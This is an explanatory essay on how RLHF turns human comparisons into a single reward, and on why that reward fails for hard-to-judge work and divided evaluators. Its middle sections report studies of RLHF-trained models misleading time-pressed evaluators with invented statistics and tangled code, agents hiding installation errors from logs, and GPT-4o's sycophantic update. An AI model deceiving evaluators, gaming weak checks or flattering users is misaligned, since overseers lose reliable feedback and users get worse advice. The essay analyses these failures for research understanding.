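# Why one reward model cannot summarise complex human feedback, and what could replace it

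## How human comparisons become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. A person compares two outputs and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices by scoring each output, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that score highly. Developers use RLHF mostly on large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. These models learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage, but need further training to follow instructions dependably.

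RLHF exists because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Unlike a win at chess, the faithfulness of a summary or the tact of a piece of advice can't be settled by a rule. But people can often recognise the better of two summaries, and RLHF uses their judgements in place of a formula. It reduces them to one number per output, which doesn't record who judged it, how long they looked or how sure they were. Little information is lost when outputs are easy to judge and the judges want the same thing, but more is lost when a task takes an expert an hour to assess, or when people disagree for good reasons.

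### Collecting the comparisons

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair on average. Each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and it is hard to see how anyone would write a reward for that by hand. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks. When contractors said they could not compare two clips, the researchers left that pair out of the training data.

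Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to give a model's writing a particular style. For summarisation they used 60,000, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The evaluators liked these summaries very much, possibly because they were judging by simple rules of thumb.

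Before collecting comparisons, developers usually train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This produces a starting policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Sampling the policy twice on the same prompt normally yields two different responses. An evaluator, who may be a hired annotator, an expert or a user, then chooses between them.

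*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes models that summarised Reddit posts. In one post, a young man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow, at the beach, and asks for tips. One machine summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. Another leaves that out but includes that this is his first date and that they are cycling to the beach. An evaluator who sees both has to pick one, and the reward model receives only that choice.

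Some developers also ask people how strongly they prefer a response. Crowdworkers gave these ratings for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early account of how the company Anthropic trained its assistants. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, as plain wins and losses.

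### From choices to scores

The reward model has to turn these wins and losses into numbers. It is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. What links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

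The left side is the probability that an evaluator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given the prompt $x$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ with $e \approx 2.718$, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reward model gives the first response a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the formula gives a 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%, chance that an evaluator picks the first. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings estimating how likely one is to beat the other. Since the zero point is arbitrary, developers fix it by convention. Stiennon and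 colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

Training runs the formula backwards, from observed choices to the scores that best explain them. It minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of comparisons, $y_w$ the response that the evaluator chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the collection. If the first response scores 2 and the second scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the evaluator chose the first and 1.31 when they chose the second. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. This widens the gap between the scores a little when the evaluator chose the higher-scoring response, and narrows it by more when they chose the lower-scoring one.

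If 100 evaluators judge the same pair and 73 choose the first response, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is almost exactly 1. If 90 choose it, the best gap is 2.2. If all 100 do, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, so no finite gap is best. The split among evaluators therefore determines the gap. In practice, hardly anyone collects 100 judgements of one pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence across similar prompts and responses. When the split comes from groups who want different things, minimising the average loss also amounts to a voting rule, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

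Bai and colleagues tested whether the logistic curve fits real choices by checking how often crowdworkers picked the higher-scored response at each size of score gap. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the curve very closely, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. This is decent evidence that the formula describes a pool of crowdworkers, but it doesn't explain why 27% of them preferred the lower-scored response.

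### Training against the score

In the last step the policy generates responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual choice in the early work was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in a single update. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

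The policy in training is $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The first term is the average score of its responses. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and is zero if the two are identical. A response that has become ten times as likely as at the start contributes $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises drift.

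Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those on which the reward model trained. To show what happens when the penalty is too weak, they trained policies to different degrees against an early reward model and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the predicted score kept rising while people's preference fell, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries people liked less. Bai and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. A policy trained against one model also scored well on the other for about 150,000 training samples, after which the two models' scores diverged.

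The objective has an exact solution, which shows what $\beta$ does to a divided opinion:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the two responses from before, with scores of 2 and 1, are the only ones possible and the starting model gives them equal probability. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives the first response 73% of the time, the same share as the evaluators who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of the first response are about 22,000 to 1, so users will almost never see the second, even though more than a quarter of evaluators would have picked it.

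Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same result without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the solution above to write the reward as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, so a developer can apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy's own probabilities and train directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. This procedure is a good deal simpler, but it makes the same assumptions about people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that DPO still relies on one hidden score per response and the same curve relating score differences to choices.

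### Five assumptions about the people who choose

For the final score to mean what developers want it to mean, five things have to hold.

1. The evaluator can tell which output is better. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A reward model fitted to those choices gives points for broken links.

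2. The answer reflects a stable preference. The score $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the response and on nothing else. It has no place for the order in which the responses appeared, the wording of the question or the evaluator's mood that afternoon.

3. Evaluators differ only by random error. There is no term for the person in $r(x,y)$ either. Liu and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Christiano and colleagues did adjust the formula for human fallibility, by supposing that people answer at random 10% of the time, but this too treats a deviant answer as a slip.

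4. Preferences do not run in circles. If response A has a higher score than B, and B a higher score than C, then A has a higher score than C, because numbers behave that way. The formula even fixes the amount: gaps of 1 and 1 add up to 2, so evaluators must choose A over C about 88% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, observe that real preferences can form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons.

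5. Choice frequencies reveal how much better an output is. Imagine that every evaluator prefers the version of an answer without a typing error, while only 73% notice that another answer corrects a dangerous drug dose. The typing error gets the larger gap in score.

None of these has to hold perfectly for the method to be useful, and its early record is very good.

### Summaries in 2020, instructions in 2022

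Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected 64,832 comparisons of short summaries. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries and evaluators tended to prefer those. After a correction for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was still preferred to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

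The method suited this task partly because a summary ran to only a few dozen words, so an evaluator could check it against the post. The researchers also more or less built in a single standard. They defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, then trained the evaluators to apply that definition through detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. Evaluators agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2 points). Where the goal is to reproduce one group's standard, it is fair to treat departures from it as error. Even so, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time (±4 points), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

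Instruction following was a much wider task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that about 40 contractors helped to train. The reward model's training data contained a contractor's ranking of four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the data held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, many closely related. Evaluators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

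The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced none of it, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. Ouyang and colleagues also split their contractors into five groups and tested whether a reward model trained on four of them could predict the fifth group's preferences. It was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors it had trained on. So the model had learned something that carried over to new people, at least those hired through the same agencies.

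An agreement rate of 73% could reflect either random mistakes or real differences in preference. Suppose all contractors share one standard, and each independently slips on 16% of pairs. Two contractors then agree on $0.84^2 + 0.16^2$, or about 73%, of pairs. Now suppose that nobody slips, but on each pair 16% of the contractors consistently want something different from the rest. Two contractors picked at random again agree about 73% of the time. Only the first case fits the Bradley-Terry account, and telling the two apart requires repeating questions to the same people. InstructGPT's data could not separate them because, to save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to a particular set of contractors working under OpenAI's instructions, and that no system could match everyone's preferences at once.

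In Anthropic's project of the same year, Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The core dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from attempts to provoke harmful responses. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. The tasks and the people also differed between the two projects, so the looser instructions alone may not explain the lower figure.

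### Preference training in late 2026

RLHF was the main post-training method in 2022 and is now one of several. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), a December lecture by a researcher who has worked on several openly released models, lists three ways of training a language model after pre-training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a unit test replaces human judgement. The lecture includes estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning grow from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026. Most of that growth is probably not preference training, since the lecture describes today's large reinforcement learning runs as training AI agents in about a million task environments.

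Human preferences are still needed alongside automatic checks. Liu and colleagues call the two complementary, because a check works only where someone can define a correct result, and it usually misses qualities such as tone, helpfulness and safety.

Outsiders know little about how the leading developers now gather and use human comparisons. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Open data is scarce partly because human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and many teams now use judgements from AI models instead. The mix of human and AI judgements behind the newest systems is not public either.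 Researchers who want to study how evaluators differ can use academic collections such as PRISM. According to Liu and colleagues, it records the reactions of 1,500 people in 75 countries to 21 language models, together with details about each person. Outsiders therefore have to measure human disagreement largely from data other than the comparisons that shaped the assistants most people use.

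## When the work is too hard to judge quickly

Most people can tell which of two short summaries is better. An argument about a long story, a program or a financial model is much harder to judge, because a proper check can take longer than anyone is willing to pay for. An evaluator in a hurry has to rely on signs of quality such as a confident tone, a quotation or a passing test, all of which a wrong response can have.

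### Correct, approved, and predicted to be approved

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that nearly coincide on easy tasks:

- The correct reward, $R^*$, is what a response deserves. A program gets 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Where no automatic check exists, finding $R^*$ can take several experts with no time limit.
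- The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what one person approves in the time available.
- The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is what the reward model predicts that this person will approve.

RLHF raises $R^{\text{train}}$. Developers often measure progress with $R^{\text{human}}$, although $R^*$ is what they want.

Training widens the gap between approval and correctness because it favours high-scoring responses, and a convincing mistake scores as high as a correct answer. Suppose a starting policy answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time, makes a convincing mistake 20% of the time and makes an obvious mistake the other 60%. A hurried evaluator approves both the correct answers and the convincing mistakes, or 40% of all responses. A reward model that predicts the evaluator's approval perfectly scores approved responses 1 and obvious mistakes 0.

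Training the policy with $\beta = 0.25$ multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is about 55 for an approved response and 1 for an obvious mistake. After rescaling, correct answers and convincing mistakes each make up almost 49% of responses, and obvious mistakes less than 3%. Correctness has more than doubled, but approval has risen from 40% to 97%, so the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 49. The evaluator used to catch three mistakes in four and now catches about one in twenty. More training on the same score wouldn't help, because the score does not distinguish a correct answer from a convincing mistake. If convincing mistakes are easier to learn than correct answers, or score a little higher because they read better, correctness may not improve at all.

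### The experiment with three-minute and ten-minute checks

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks where they could compute $R^*$. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words). It chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek-Coder model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems from the APPS benchmark, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

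The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One was task-specific, fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was general, fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two AI models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

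For the reading task, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. They earned more for correct verdicts.

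| Set-up | Change in approval | Change in correctness | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | little or none | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | little or none | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

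The error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the mistakes were while holding their number fixed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators of the trained model did worse than chance.

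Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators got worse (between 71% and 90%, depending on the set-up), so a few gullible people don't explain it either.

The outputs suggest how this happened. In one reading example, the trained model used invented statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. In one programming example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its faulty logic was in a separate, clearly named function where an evaluator could easily find it. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but its logic was so tangled that evaluators relied on their own tests instead, all of which it passed.

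As a control, the researchers trained the models directly on $R^*$. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### How far the result carries

Wen and colleagues acknowledge some limits. They studied only two kinds of task and did not compare evaluators of different ability. The evaluators gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and they might have been harder to fool if they had given more detailed feedback. The programming reward came from a rule the researchers wrote, although it tracked human verdicts well.

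Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection in 2026, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had wanted to build on the experiment, and noticed that their copy of the trained reading model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each story to at most 482 tokens before passing it to the policy, and in 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. Under those conditions the policy could hardly learn to be right, and the main thing it could learn was to argue persuasively.

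Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before answering, and trained it against a general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a fall from about 52% to about 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the models the full story.

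Wen's team replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That fairly describes the evaluators, who had three minutes for 3,800 words that take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. It defends cutting the policy's text less convincingly, since a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read the story. The two reading results are best read as showing what RLHF does when neither the policy nor the reward model can determine the truth, and we can't assume the effects would be as large in better-built systems.

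Cutting is less of a problem for the programming result, because it affected about a third of the problem descriptions and the policy could still learn to write working programs for the rest. But the code also capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues measured accuracy in their replication but did not rerun the human study. Accuracy can rise while the remaining mistakes become harder to catch, as in the example with $\beta = 0.25$. Their repaired model is still wrong 28% of the time, and we do not know whether people catch its mistakes more or less often than they did before training.

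Related work is consistent with the original finding but doesn't establish the size of the effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) fine-tuned a model with RLHF and counted four kinds of misleading language, including weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). After fine-tuning, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, up 48% from the starting model, but all four kinds of misleading language became more common on the study's Marketplace benchmark.

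### What an hour per comparison buys

The obvious remedy is to give evaluators more time, and *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows what that involves. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, built by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Its tasks, such as producing a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a slide deck, take a professional about seven hours on average.

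Experts in the relevant occupation graded the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. They read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The grading was not fully blind, because some models had recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

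To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues turned each verdict on a model's work into a number $H$: 1 if the expert preferred it to the human's, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |H_1 - H_2|\,\big]$$

A pair of experts scores 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. Agreement was 70.8%, averaged over pairs of experts and then over pieces of work. Two experts tossing coins would reach 50%, and two choosing at random between win, loss and tie would reach about 56%.

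Ties count for half marks, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the 73% among InstructGPT's contractors. Still, even after more than an hour of attention, the experts were far from unanimous. Some of the disagreement probably comes from missed errors. Some comes from taste, since the experts also weighed structure, style and format, and experts can also disagree on principle. When a second set of experts looked at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they rated GPT-5's version better about 23% of the time.

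GDPval tests models and does not train them, but its timings make it possible to estimate what careful comparisons would cost as training data. Take 30,000 comparisons, somewhat fewer than Wen and colleagues used for their general reward model, and a working year of 2,000 hours:

| Time per comparison | Total time | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 500 hours | 0.25 |
| 1 hour | 30,000 hours | 15 |
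| 109 minutes | 54,500 hours | 27 |

The last row uses the average time GDPval's experts took when they first graded a task. Patwardhan and colleagues value that time at $86 based on median wages, though they think this is too low for people this experienced. Even at that price, 30,000 comparisons would cost about $2.6 million. Fifteen people could do the one-hour version in a year, so a large company could afford it. It would be harder to find enough qualified people in each of 44 occupations, and to repeat the comparisons whenever the policy changed enough to make the old ones outdated.

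Each comparison yields one binary choice, which carries at most one bit of information whether it took the expert a minute or an hour. GDPval's experts also wrote detailed justifications, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use them. The loss is the same whether the rejected memo was usable but slightly weaker or gave dangerous advice. Marking by criteria keeps more of what the expert noticed. Critiques and debate between AI models aim to reduce the time experts need. Without such help, a developer on a budget will be tempted to buy quick judgements, and Wen and colleagues note that users of crowdsourced comparison sites may spend only about a minute on each comparison.

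### Work the evaluator never sees

More time doesn't help evaluators judge events they can't see. An AI agent that installs software, searches the web or edits files does much of its work in the background, and a person may judge it from a log or a final message. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does in this situation.

Let $s$ stand for everything that happened in a run and $G(s)$ for its true value to the user. The evaluator sees only $O(s)$, such as the log, and forms a belief $B$ about what might have produced it. The evaluator then judges the run by the average value of those possibilities:

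$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\big[\,G(s')\,\big]$$

With enough comparisons, the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, and the policy learns to produce runs that look good in the log.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install graphics software. It can skip the installation, try it normally, or try it with a setting that discards error messages. A success leaves the same log whether or not the setting is on. To illustrate the incentive to hide errors with made-up numbers, suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, skipping 0, a visible failure −6, and a hidden failure −8 because the user finds out later. When the log shows neither a success nor an error, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the installation. The evaluator therefore values such a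 log at −0.8.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value judging by the log |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.8 |
| Tries it and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Tries it and hides errors | 1 | 4.6 |

Showing errors is best for the user, but RLHF will teach the agent to hide them. It would teach the agent to show them only if the evaluator believed that more than 75% of silent logs hide a failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better than the honest one because the evaluator overestimates it more. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, since it only has to repeat what evaluators preferred.

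Suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation is silent by default, but the agent can choose to print a long log that the user would rather not read. If the evaluator suspects that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print the log every time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. A very trusting evaluator, however, teaches the agent to skip the installation altogether. No single level of suspicion is safe for every task, because the right level depends on what silence means in each one.

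Their main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same observations. If RLHF's best policy isn't truly best, and a truly best policy isn't the one RLHF would choose, then RLHF's choice must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the truly best policy. The argument also applies to DPO, which learns from the same judgements.

A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believed could account for those beliefs when interpreting their feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators, and the correction found the best policy in three of four test cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons in that case did not contain enough information to identify the right reward. In practice, evaluators' beliefs differ, and nobody forms a complete belief about what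 is happening inside a computer. The examples are deliberately tiny, so they show that the incentive exists but not how strong it is in a commercial agent.

### One verdict on many steps

Even an evaluator who sees everything gives only one verdict on the whole run. An agent may take fifty steps to produce a report, some of them excellent and some of them mistakes that it later repaired. Basic reinforcement learning changes the policy in the direction

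$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $h_t$ is everything that came before it, and $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the change in the policy that makes the action more likely. The same score $r(x,y)$ multiplies every step. If the run scores well, its mistakes become more likely along with its good decisions. Practical algorithms subtract an estimate of the expected score, which reduces the noise, but they have to work out from the same final verdicts which steps deserved the credit.

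In principle, enough data solves this. Lang and colleagues cite a result that unlimited comparisons of whole, fully observed runs determine each run's total value, up to a constant. These comparisons don't always determine the value of each step, but the totals are enough to identify the best policy.

A rough calculation shows why the assumption matters. Suppose each of fifty steps independently adds or subtracts one point of quality, and a perfect evaluator compares two runs. If one run is certain to get a particular step right and everything else is random, that run wins 54% of the time. Telling 54% from a coin toss with ordinary statistical confidence takes about 600 comparisons, or 600 hours at an hour each. Steps in real work depend on one another, and one decisive error can ruin a whole report, so some steps are much easier to learn about than this. But as runs get longer, each comparison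 reveals less about a typical step and takes longer to judge. Feedback on individual steps would help where someone can judge them, and so would automatic checks along the way.

### When the consequences come after the verdict

Even a response that is easy to read can be hard to judge if its effects are hard to foresee, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, and as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

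OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. Its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blames the mistake on too much focus on short-term feedback.

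The checks before launch relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to make launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive feedback from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

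A user who taps thumbs-up is probably reporting honestly that the reply was pleasant. But if the reply advised them to quit a job or confront a relative, they may not know whether the advice was good until weeks later, when the rating is already in the training data. Having longer to read the reply would not have helped them find out sooner.

The episode has different strengths as evidence about RLHF from the experiment by Wen and colleagues, because it happened in a commercial product where nobody was trying to demonstrate a failure. But OpenAI made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Chandna and colleagues also warn against treating users' ratings and paid annotators' judgements as equivalent. They accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that the reading and programming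 experiment shows how often training on annotator feedback does so. An annotator can follow instructions to penalise flattery, whereas a user rating a reply about their own life has no such instructions and has a personal stake in the answer.

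## Unstable answers and real disagreement among evaluators

Careful evaluators can disagree with one another, and even with their own answers from a few days earlier. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. GDPval's experts, who spent more than an hour on each comparison, agreed about 71% of the time. These figures don't show whether anything went wrong in the remaining cases, or what it was.

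### What an agreement rate leaves out

Evaluators can agree 73% of the time if they share one standard and each independently mislabels 16% of pairs, or if they make no errors but their preferences split 84 to 16. The dissenting labels are errors in the first case, but in the second they accurately report what people want.

Asking the same people again can separate the two. Let $p_i$ be the chance that evaluator $i$ picks the first response whenever this pair comes up, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these chances across evaluators. The chance that two different people agree ($A$) and the chance that one person gives the same answer twice ($S$) are

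$$A = \bar p^{\,2} + (1-\bar p)^2, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\,p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\,\big], \qquad S - A = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

If everyone has the same chance of picking the first response, people agree with their own earlier answers no more often than with a stranger's. The gap between these two rates of agreement is twice the variance in that chance across people.

| Population | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves |
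|---|---|---|
| One standard, everyone slips 16% of the time | 73% | 73% |
| Tastes split 90 to 10, everyone slips 8% of the time | 73% | 85% |
| Tastes split 84 to 16, nobody slips | 73% | 100% |

This assumes that people don't remember their first answer. Memory would make them look steadier than they are, so a retest needs a delay.

Collecting more labels cannot replace a retest. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people react to advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly splits its human judgements into random halves and compares the average preferences in each. The reliability is about 0.97, so the averages are highly reproducible. But if a large population splits 84 to 16, each random half will also split about 84 to 16, whether the split comes from unstable answers or real disagreement.

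### Four reasons for the same label

Imagine that a user asks whether to move a parent with dementia into a care home. One response compares costs and waiting lists. The other offers sympathy and suggests ways to manage at home. Four evaluators choose the second response as more helpful, each for a different reason:

- Carelessness: one evaluator skims both responses and clicks on the wrong one.
- No real preference: one reads both, has no view, and picks one because the form requires an answer.
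- A different reading of the question: one takes "helpful" to mean comforting, although the developer meant informative.
- Different values: one believes that children ought to look after their parents at home.

The reward model receives the same label from all four. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out what their labels measure before choosing how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many of them had no opinion. Later researchers found that adding a "don't know" option changed the results considerably.

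People can also have something between a settled preference and no preference. They often construct a judgement on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and the wording of the question affects which ones do. For example, people make different choices when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Such a judgement contains some information about what the person cares about, but it may not carry over to a differently worded question.

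Differences in how evaluators interpret a question are harder to detect, because each evaluator's answers can be stable. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Someone who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, when the developer meant something else, will still answer consistently when retested.

### Asking the same person twice

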